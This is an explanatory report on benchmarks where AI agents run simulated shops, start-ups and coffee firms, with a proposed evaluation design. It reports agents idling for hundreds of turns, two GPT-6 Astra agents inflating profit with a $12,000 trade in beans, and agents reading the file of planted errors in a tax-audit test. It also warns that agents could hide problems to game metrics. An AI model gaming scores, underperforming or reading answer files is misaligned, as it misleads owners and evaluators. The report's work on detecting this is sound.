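Several agents did less work as their runs went on. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max used its tools in 68% of its half-day turns at first and in 23% in the final quarter. In one run with Hermes, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover. It then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns, although it could still have improved the shop.

Other agents kept working but acted on false assumptions. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, assuming that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Each product in this simulator has its own demand, so removing one does nothing for the others. Qwen3.7-Max once stopped adding products with 83 days left, after misremembering day 285 as the end of the year.

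Agents also differed in how they handled delayed refunds and complaints. In the runs that the team examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced these problems to a product and replaced it, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro left such products on sale. After removing a popular but risky product, the participants also searched for a similar one, which kept the demand and avoided the refunds.

Most of these mistakes led to missed sales, so they don't appear in the shop's order records or fines. The team found them by reading what the agents did and comparing their shops with the human ones. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulation of a year in online retail, scores negotiation, fraud avoidance, solvency and three other skills separately from profit. Scores like these can help find the cause of a poor result sooner.

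### A start-up whose payroll keeps growing

Unlike MerchantBench, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes staff to pay. It gives an agent a simulated start-up with $200,000, eight employees and one year to make as much money as possible. The agent can't hire or fire anyone, and it earns money only by completing contracts it picks from a marketplace. Each contract has a client, a reward, a deadline and an amount of work in one of four fields, such as research or data engineering.

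The agent then decides who does the work. Employees differ in speed from field to field, so a highly paid senior employee may be slow at research. Anyone assigned to two contracts at once works at half speed on each. Suppose a contract requires 1,000 units of work within seven working days, and four employees each complete five units an hour. They produce 180 units in a nine-hour day and finish in under six days. If the agent gives them two such contracts at once, they need about 11 days and miss both deadlines.

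Everyone who worked on a completed contract becomes more productive but also gets a raise, set at 1% in the standard version. Based on the salary ranges in the paper, the monthly payroll starts at around $45,000. If all eight people work on 50 successful contracts, it rises by at least half, to $67,500 or more. Assigning four people to each contract would roughly halve that increase. Adding an employee to a contract can therefore help meet its deadline but increase payroll in every later month.

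With about a third of the clients, the amount of work at least triples once the agent accepts a contract, while the deadline stays the same. In the example above, the four employees would then need almost 17 days. If the firm misses a deadline, it earns nothing, pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward and loses standing in that field. These clients' rewards look attractive, so the agent can recognize them only by their record of failed contracts.

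As trust with a good client grows, its contracts need up to 50% less work, but working for one client slightly weakens trust with the others. The agent sees only its latest 20 turns, so it has to keep permanent notes on which clients to avoid.

### Bankruptcies and model costs

Each of the 12 models had three runs. The average funds below come from He and colleagues' leaderboard, and the other columns come from their paper.

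| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | API cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,270,000 | 0 of 3 | $86.07 |
| GLM-5 | $1,210,000 | 0 of 3 | $7.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1,000,000 | 0 of 3 | $23.08 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $409,000 | 1 of 3 | $1.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | $1.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $203,000 | 1 of 3 | $0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $138,000 | 2 of 3 | $1.34 |
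| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104,000 | 2 of 3 | $18.06 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | $91,000 | 2 of 3 | $1.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,000 | 2 of 3 | $7.36 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $39,000 | 2 of 3 | $0.41 |
| Grok 4.20 | $25,000 | 2 of 3 | $5.03 |

The paper's table adds up to 14 bankruptcies in 36 runs. The leaderboard shows ten, because it lists one bankruptcy instead of two for each of GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Nano. A simple program that always took the best-paid contract and assigned everyone to it went bankrupt all three times.

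He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to the trap clients. No whole number of bankruptcies out of 14 or ten rounds to 47%, so the figure may refer to missed deadlines, which they also sort by cause. The three best models accepted far fewer of the trap clients' contracts than the others did, because they detected the extra work and wrote rules against those clients.

Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. It averaged about seven at once. The researchers describe this as a gap between reasoning and action, but their prompt told the model to "run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". That instruction may have contributed, though taking on far too many contracts was still Sonnet's error.

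Avoiding bankruptcy doesn't prove good judgment either. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12 contracts from trap clients and failed every one, but it completed enough other work to survive. Sonnet, by contrast, went bankrupt in two of its three runs, so the other must have finished at about $310,000 to give an average of $104,000.

The API cost makes little difference to these totals because the simulated contracts pay far more than a small café earns. It matters more when choosing a model, since GLM-5 made about 95% as much as Opus 4.6 at less than a tenth of the API cost. The lowest costs in the table may be misleading, however, because a run that goes bankrupt ends early and uses fewer tokens.

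### A coffee market where every firm wants a profit

The agent has no competitors in either of these simulations. *CoffeeBench*, by researchers at Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, has two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an AI agent. Farmers grow the beans, roasters process them, and retailers sell them to simulated consumers over 90 days. Every firm starts with $7,000 and some stock. The agents negotiate by message, and sellers can give buyers up to 90 days to pay.

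The researchers tested each model as Roaster A while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The score is net income, which covers the full 90 days:

net income = revenue − cost of goods sold − operating expenses − interest paid + interest received

Revenue counts when the goods arrive, even if the buyer hasn't paid yet. Operating expenses include a fixed daily charge and spoiled beans, because roasted coffee keeps for only 21 days. Leftover stock loses value at the end if its market price is below its cost.

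Roaster A's income depends on the prices it can get from the other agents. A kilogram of green beans costs $3 to roast and yields 0.85 kilograms of roasted coffee. If green beans cost $6 a kilogram, roasted coffee costs $10.59 a kilogram to make, and selling it at $15 a kilogram earns $4.41. If the roaster negotiates the farmer's price down to $4, the same sale earns $6.76.

| Roaster A run by | Roaster A's net income | Rival roaster's | Both farmers' | API cost |
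|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,900 ± 3,500 | $2,200 | $3,100 | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,400 ± 800 | $3,500 | $10,500 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,600 ± 1,400 | −$400 | $10,400 | $156 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,000 ± 900 | $400 | $5,300 | $34 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,600 ± 600 | $3,500 | $5,500 | $60 |
| Rule-based program | $3,200 ± 3,500 | $10,300 | $4,500 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,600 ± 900 | $900 | $9,700 | $38 |
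| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,500 ± 20 | $200 | $12,700 | $2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$200 ± 1,000 | −$1,000 | $8,800 | $20 |
| Program that only waits | −$2,800 | $15,700 | $700 | – |

The rival roaster best shows why competition matters. It ran on the same model with the same settings in every row, yet its average income ranged from a loss of $1,000 to a profit of $15,700. Against a competitor that did nothing, it earned almost as much as the best model in the test. Any one of these figures alone would give a badly distorted idea of how good the model is.

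Sonnet 5.5 leads largely because it paid its suppliers less. On average it offered farmers 15% less than they asked, and it eventually paid about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. The six firms together earned $44,000 when Sonnet ran Roaster A and $54,300 when GPT-6 Astra did. An owner may not mind the lower total, but Sonnet would have less bargaining power in a market with dozens of buyers. It could push prices this low because the farmers had only two roasters to sell to.

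In 30-day runs, the researchers also replaced Sonnet in the other five firms with a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash. The five models they tested this way ranked in the same order as before, but Sonnet's income as Roaster A rose from $4,324 to $7,920. The ranking was less stable when the models took on different roles. Opus 5.5 did best as a farmer and GPT-6 Astra as a retailer.

### Cash, assets or income

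YC-Bench is the only one of the three that scores the final cash balance. Its payroll makes a high balance harder to reach than in Vending-Bench, because staff must be paid every month whether or not they have work. But the score doesn't count what the firm has committed to pay next year. Giving everyone a raise in the last week doesn't lower an agent's score, and two start-ups with the same cash score the same even if their payrolls are very different.

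MerchantBench and CoffeeBench avoid some of these problems by counting money that customers still owe. This is fairer to a growing business, but agents can inflate the figure. Rival roasters swapped overpriced coffee, which increased both firms' sales, and agents made similar trades when the researchers instead set a target for net income and switched off the final revaluation of stock. In one run, two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a kilogram of green beans for $12,000, about 1,700 times what it had cost.

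Each firm recorded almost $12,000 in profit and kept its new kilogram on the books at $12,000. Neither had to pay before the run ended, so a cash score would have shown no gain. One roaster then refused real orders because roasting would have used up the overpriced beans first. The agents made such inflated trades in all three runs without the revaluation and in one of three with it. Net income is therefore a better measure than cash only if someone checks the trade prices used to calculate it.

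### What three runs can show

Three runs are enough to establish the largest gaps. In CoffeeBench, Sonnet 5.5 finished more than $10,000 ahead of Opus 5.5, several times what the variation between runs would explain. The human lead in MerchantBench is also too large for chance variation between the AI runs to explain. Qwen3.7-Max's results with Hermes had a standard deviation of about 55% of their average, but none of three runs with that average and spread could have reached half the human mean.

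Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. In CoffeeBench, Sonnet led GPT-6 Astra by about $1,600, but Sonnet's own results varied by $3,500, so either could be the better roaster. Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are also too close to rank in MerchantBench. In YC-Bench, Opus 4.6 led GLM-5 by $60,000, but one of its three runs ended at $750,000, which means the other two averaged about $1.53 million. With runs that far apart, the lead is very weak evidence that Opus 4.6 is better.

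Three runs are even less useful for estimating the risk of rare disasters. A model that goes bankrupt half the time has a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three. The three YC-Bench models with the highest funds had no bankruptcies in their three runs, which is encouraging but not enough to show that their risk is low.

### Have newer models changed the rankings?

The YC-Bench ranking changed within weeks. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks, listed Claude Opus 4.7 as the new leader in April with about $1.71 million, $445,000 more than Opus 4.6. This is probably a real improvement, but Opus 4.6's own runs differed from each other by more than $445,000.

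In an earlier version of *CoffeeBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned sensibly but repeatedly did nothing, and so earned little. The benchmark has since replaced its whole list of models. Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, made a profit of about $5,000 at its highest reasoning setting. At the lowest setting it took about a quarter as many actions and lost $543, so the newer model can still do too little when it reasons less.

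The order of Anthropic's models has changed too. Sonnet 4.6 finished far behind Opus 4.6 in YC-Bench, whereas Sonnet 5.5 earned almost three times as much as Opus 5.5 in CoffeeBench. The two tests reward different skills, so this doesn't prove that Sonnet models have overtaken Opus models at running businesses in general. Results also depend on the software framework. With a different one, Opus 5.5 averaged $12,194 in CoffeeBench, more than twice its score in the main test.

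MerchantBench's 27.3% figure dates from July 2026. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5.5 models are newer than anything in its table and may have narrowed the gap. A new model would have to earn almost four times as much as the best combination did in July to match the three beginners.

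## What each test could detect, and how to design a better one

The table compares the main simulations and live operations by what their headline metrics include. "Counted" means a cost changes the headline metric. "Visible" means researchers or reporters have described the cost but the metric leaves it out. "Absent" means the cost can't arise in the test, or the main published results don't cover it. The last two columns give the number of runs per model and the number of people who did the same task.

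| Test (headline metric) | Waste | Errors | Staff time | Token cost | Outstanding obligations | Conduct | Repeated trials | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, 2025 (net worth) | Visible | Counted | Absent | Visible | Absent | Visible | 5 runs | 1 person |
| Vending-Bench 2 (bank balance) | Counted | Counted | Absent | Counted | Visible | Visible | 5 or 6 runs | Absent |
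| MerchantBench (net assets) | Absent | Counted | Absent | Absent | Counted | Absent | 3 runs | 3 people |
| YC-Bench (cash) | Absent | Counted | Counted | Visible | Absent | Absent | 3 runs | Absent |
| CoffeeBench (net income) | Counted | Counted | Absent | Visible | Counted | Visible | 3 runs | Absent |
| Office vending machines (sales) | Absent | Visible | Visible | Absent | Visible | Visible | Absent | Absent |
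| Stockholm café (sales) | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Absent | Absent |
| Andon Market (bank balance) | Counted | Counted | Visible | Visible | Absent | Visible | Absent | Absent |

Errors count only if they cost money before the test ends. Excess stock counts in Andon Market because buying it immediately reduces the account balance. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists a token charge among the agent's instructions, so token cost is marked "Counted" for Vending-Bench 2 on the assumption that the simulator deducts that charge.

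Researchers can repeat a simulation, but most simulations leave out costs that can bankrupt a small business. Of the five in the table, only YC-Bench has a payroll. A live shop faces all of these costs, including wages and stale bread. But each live shop opened only once, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. None of the eight headline metrics penalizes lying.

An evaluator could get the benefits of both live and simulated tests by keeping full records of a live shop and then repeating its most important decisions in a simulation. The steps below are in the order the evaluator would need them.

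### Before opening day

Before the test, the evaluator writes down what to measure, for how long, and what counts as a serious error. Otherwise, they could too easily report only the agent's best two weeks. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, followed such a plan when they tested agents that audit the tax filings of invented Brazilian companies. When the scoring software failed a planned check in the third round, they labelled all of that round's results exploratory. They also withdrew two earlier claims about the benefit of letting agents see scanned pages, because the benefit disappeared when they generated new companies.

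The measurement period should end only when the obligations from it are settled. MerchantBench runs until every open order has reached its outcome. A café could stop the trial after twelve weeks but keep the accounts open for another month to count late invoices and refunds. It would then record any unused vouchers as debts.

Set-up costs need their own list, showing who pays each bill. It should appear beside the list of other costs, because a saving on one can raise the other. At the Stockholm café, Mona bought a cheap cold plate instead of a sandwich refrigerator, and the café later threw out sandwiches.

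### A cost record the agent can't edit

The bank, the suppliers, the payroll service and the AI provider should send their records directly to the evaluator. The agent needs to know its costs, so it can read a copy, but it should not be able to change the original. If someone finds a mistake, they add a correcting entry and leave the old one in place.

A hash chain makes secret changes in a ledger easy to spot. Software calculates a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes a bill from 900 to 600, the codes for that entry and every entry after it no longer match. Theodoro and Theodoro built such a ledger into their second system. A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded, so the evaluator still has to compare entries with invoices and delivery notes.

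The evaluator's notes also have to be out of the agent's reach. In the first version of the Brazilian test, the agents could open a file with information about the planted errors. In most of the runs the researchers checked, the agents had read it, so the researchers couldn't tell from the results how well the agents audit.

### Why the agent should not be the only bookkeeper

An agent that keeps its own accounts may misstate them by accident. In its 2025 AccountingBench test, the startup Penrose gave models a year of financial data from a real software company and compared their books with a certified accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later in the year the balances were off by more than 15%, or about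 half a million dollars.

The errors compounded. The models sometimes recorded transactions before interpreting the source data correctly, then had difficulty fixing them, and eventually stopped making corrections. An owner who checked the books carefully after one month and then trusted them would have missed nearly all of the damage.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also make mistakes on hard accounting work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting invoices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average but got 9.5% of tasks completely right on a single attempt. The top models usually found the right documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one task, Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000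 of restricted money.

Even newer models have similar trouble with tax work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark has 50 professional tax assignments. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached the pass mark in 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 4.8%. These scores probably understate how well an agent would keep a café's books, because those books are much simpler and because Benchek and colleagues chose the companies on which earlier models had done worst.

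A model's summary can also be inconsistent with its own entries. *FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on 710 sets of accounting records, and the best produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time. *FinBalance* also rebuilt each balance sheet from the model's journal entries, and the rebuilt sheets scored differently from those the model had reported. Ordinary accounting software adds up entries without mistakes, so an evaluator should use it for all totals.

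Agents can still help with bookkeeping. Public Accountant also describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants who used AI tools finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality. In a shop, the agent could draft the entries while a person or a separate program matches them to the bank statement. This also removes a conflict of interest. An agent whose score depends on this month's profit shouldn't decide whether a bill belongs to next month.

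### Stock, staff time and errors

Someone other than the agent should count the stock at regular intervals. Starting stock plus what the business bought, minus ending stock, gives the amount that left the shelves. The part that customers didn't buy is waste, including theft and spoiled food.

waste rate = cost of wasted stock ÷ (cost of stock sold + cost of wasted stock)

The invented café in the first section sold goods that had cost it 7,000 and wasted another 1,500, so its waste rate was 17.6% of the 8,500 total. Dividing by the cost of everything the café bought would let an agent improve its waste rate by ordering too much. The agent bought 4,000 of extra stock that week, which would have cut the rate to 12%.

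The next measure uses the log of human help described for Andon Market.

interventions per week = number of interventions ÷ number of weeks

This number doesn't measure how long each mistake lasted. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, includes among its measures the average time to detect a failure and the average time to recover from it. Suppose an agent forgets the milk order on Friday, a barista notices on Monday, and the milk arrives on Tuesday. Detection took three days and recovery took one more. Another shop might have just as many interventions but catch every mistake within an hour.

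The evaluator then puts a price on each error, using invoices where possible.

error cost per 100 sales = total cost of errors ÷ number of sales × 100

Suppose the invented café made 400 sales that week. Its emergency deliveries cost 800, and the staff time spent sorting out bad orders cost another 200, for an error cost of 250 per 100 sales. These costs are already in the accounts, so the rate helps to explain the result and shouldn't be subtracted from it again.

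full operating result = sales − recorded running costs − (hours of unpaid help × hourly rate)

For the same café, this gives the −9,800 at the bottom of the first section's table.

Some errors, such as the attempt to sell MacBooks for $5, cost nothing because a person caught them in time. The Brazilian test suggests a way to estimate their expected cost. For many missed errors, Theodoro and Theodoro multiplied the fines and unpaid tax by the chance that the tax authority would audit the company. They counted each false alarm as 250 reais, for the time someone would spend investigating it. An evaluator could similarly multiply the loss a blocked sale would have caused by the chance that a reviewer would miss it. If the shop would have lost $1,000 and a reviewer misses one such sale in ten, the expected cost is $100.

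The result depends on a guess about how often reviewers miss things, so the evaluator should publish results for several guesses. Theodoro and Theodoro did this with audit probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40%. One agent did about 5,100 reais worse than a rule-based program at 5% and about 3,300 reais better at 40%, although that lead could be due to chance. One assumption can therefore reverse a ranking. These figures don't measure how good the agent was, because they come from the round in which agents could read the file of clues.

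### Reading a sample of the transcripts

A test also needs a reviewer to look for misconduct in what the agent wrote. Andon Labs used two kinds of AI reviewer for its office vending machines in 2025. One checked short stretches of messages as they came in. It was cheap, but often couldn't tell whether the agent was telling the truth. The other read much longer stretches afterwards and looked for problems that developed slowly.

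People then need to check what the AI reviewers let through. Suppose a reviewer marks 5,000 emails as harmless. A person reads 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds two that contain lies. The best estimate is that the reviewer missed about 100 such emails, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to 350. Even so, the sample is large enough to show that the reviewer isn't working well.

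The evaluator can also test the reviewer before using it. Benchek and colleagues found that an AI grader agreed with the majority verdict of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 items. Spotting a lie in a negotiation is harder than checking an answer against a list, because the reviewer has to know what the other suppliers offered. A reviewer of shop emails therefore needs access to the inbox and the payment records as well as the agent's messages.

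### The same shop under a different manager

A loss is weak evidence about an agent's ability until someone else has tried to run the same shop. The fairest comparison would have an agent and a human manager take turns running it, with the same premises, staff, opening hours and budget. At each handover, the evaluator would count the stock and list the debts, so that neither manager is blamed for stock or debts the other left behind.

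A simple ordering rule is a cheaper comparison. For example, a café that sells 10 liters of milk between deliveries could restock to 12 liters at each delivery. If 5 liters are left, it orders 7. The rule can't hire a barista or answer a complaint, so a person would have to do those jobs, and the evaluator would count their hours.

Results from AutoVend and MerchantBench showed that simple rules can be hard to beat. The table shows the average loss per company from missed errors and false alarms in the second round of the Brazilian test, so lower numbers are better.

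| Quality of the scanned documents | Best rule-based program | Best system with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | R$108 | R$5,699 |
| Slightly degraded | R$1,858 | R$6,447 |
| Badly degraded | R$4,937 | R$5,986 |

The program had trouble reading poor scans, so its lead shrank as the scans got worse. In the third, exploratory round, the cheapest system used the AI model only to copy out the text of each page and left all the decisions to the rules. In 54 companies it beat a system in which an agent added its own findings to those of the rules, and it lost in none. A shop could try the same approach by having a model read the suppliers' emails and a rule decide how much to order. If this did as well as a full agent, the owner would have little reason to pay for the agent's judgment about orders.

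The evaluator also has to find out why one side won. In a set of 30 companies whose errors the researchers had reworded, an AI agent beat the rule-based program by an average of 7,514 reais. The lead came entirely from delivery stamps with the month written as a word, which the program couldn't read. A programmer could fix that with one extra rule, so the result was weak evidence that the agent understood anything that rules couldn't handle.

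### Replaying live decisions

In a live shop, the agent makes each decision only once, but the evaluator can save everything the agent knew at that moment and have it decide again in a simulation. Replaying one of the café's missed bakery deadlines 50 times would show whether the mistake is a regular weakness (the agent misses the deadline in, say, 20 replays) or bad luck (it misses only one).

Replays also allow a fair comparison between models. When GPT-5.5 took over the café from Gemini, it inherited a pile of napkins and less cash than Gemini had started with. In a replay, both models would start with the same cash, stock and unread emails.

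The evaluator can then change small details. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways, and in other trials made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models handled the failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. At the café, the evaluator could have the bakery word its deadline differently, or make the ordering page fail once.

A replay shows what the agent would decide but not what would happen next. The evaluator can check whether the agent orders bread on time, but has to guess how many customers would have bought it. Short replays of single decisions are therefore more trustworthy than long ones, which rely on more guesses.

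### Average, worst run and every run

With repeated runs, the evaluator can report the worst result and an all-runs-succeed score as well as the average. The worst result shows how badly things can go, and the all-runs-succeed score shows how often the agent succeeds in every run of a set. The evaluator has to define success in advance. For a shop, success could mean that the agent did better than the ordering rule, paid its debts and committed no disqualifying misconduct.

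Benchek and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task. The table shows their three best models. The first score averages three of the eight runs and gives credit for partly correct work. The other scores count only fully correct answers.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks right on one attempt | Right at least once in eight | Right all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
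| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |

Each model leads in at least one column, although the differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. The "at least once" column is relevant to an owner who can check eight drafts and keep the best one, while "all eight times" is relevant to one who plans to leave the agent alone. Even the best model completes only about one task in forty all eight times.

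Fable 5's failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. If it had the same 9.5% chance of success on every task, it would get 55% of tasks right at least once in eight attempts and almost none right every time. It actually got 20.1% right at least once and 1.9% right every time, so it must be good at a few tasks and very bad at many others. An agent that runs a shop may also be uneven, so the evaluator should report success separately for ordering, scheduling, refunds and permits.

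Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency with a formula in which p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

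The worst run has a different weakness. It depends on the number of runs. If one run in ten ends in disaster, five runs have only a 41% chance of including one, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Comparing the worst of five runs by one model with the worst of 29 by another is therefore unfair.

An average can also favor a system that usually does worse. In the third round of the Brazilian test, Theodoro and Theodoro compared their best rule-based program with a system that added an agent's findings to the program's. The combined system cost 679 reais less on average, a gap that could be due to chance. But it cost more in 45 of the 54 companies where the two differed, because the agent added 123 false alarms and only nine correct findings. The average was still lower because a few of the correct findings saved more than the false alarms cost. If a false alarm costs more than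 about 581 reais to investigate, the combined system becomes the more expensive one on average.

Even a detailed average is a poor guide to harm to other people. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, where 99 safe days could hide one disaster. In their simulated customer service tests, every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is also a likely mistake in a shop.

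### What 14 good days can prove

Suppose an agent runs a café for 14 days without a serious error. If each day has the same chance p of a serious error, and the days are independent, the chance of 14 clean days is (1 − p)¹⁴. The highest error rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 19%

Two perfect weeks therefore can't rule out a serious error about every five days. Longer trials narrow the range, but slowly.

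| Days without a serious error | Highest daily error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Days at a shop are seldom independent, because the agent carries over its notes, stock and suppliers. A good week can therefore make another more likely. In that case, 14 days contain less information than the formula assumes. Theodoro and Theodoro had a similar problem when they ran an agent three times on each company. The three runs faced the same errors, so the researchers based their margins of error on the number of companies rather than the number of runs.

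Some errors also take time to develop. The models in AccountingBench did well in the first month and badly later. Backlund and Petersson found that tool use dropped after about 120 days. A two-week trial would have missed both declines. A trial of a café should at least include the end of a month, when wages and rent are due, and a full cycle of ordering, spoilage and reordering for its main products.

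### Cost, novelty and gaming

The most practical objection to this design is that most café owners couldn't afford it, though a company that sells agents could. At the published token costs for Vending-Bench 2, 29 runs would cost about $23,500 with GPT-6 Astra and $3,000 with GPT-6 Sol. An owner could still do the cheapest parts, which are a direct bank feed, a weekly stock count and a log of interventions. If these took three hours a week at the invented café, they would cost 900, or 4.5% of sales.

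Not everyone needs the full design. An owner who approves every order needs less evidence than one who plans to be away for a month. The evaluator should also separate research costs from supervision costs. The full operating result should include the hours any owner would need to keep the agent in check, but not the hours needed only for the study.

Novelty is harder to deal with. If the agent always goes first, it gets more of the curious customers than the human manager. The evaluator can balance this by using the order agent, human, human, agent. If curiosity adds 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 to sales in the four periods, each manager gets 5,000 of the extra sales. Curiosity usually fades fastest at the start, so the evaluator can also leave the first few weeks out of the comparison, as long as they wrote this into the plan beforehand. The café could make the publicity more equal with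 a sign stating truthfully that it alternates between human and AI managers.

The last objection is that agents may learn to satisfy the measures without running the shop better. Rabanser and colleagues warn that "metrics can be gamed" and that good scores could create a false sense of security. An agent could cut waste by leaving the shelves half empty, or reduce interventions by hiding its problems. The evaluator therefore needs to report each measure with another that gets worse when the agent cheats. For example, the waste rate can be paired with the number of products that sold out, and interventions with the number of errors that nobody corrected in time.

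It also helps if the agent doesn't know every measure. A plan published before the trial could end up in the agent's search results or a later model's training data. To fix the plan in advance without revealing it, the evaluator can calculate a code from it, as in a hash chain, and publish only the code before the shop opens. After the trial, the evaluator releases the plan, and anyone can check that it produces the same code.
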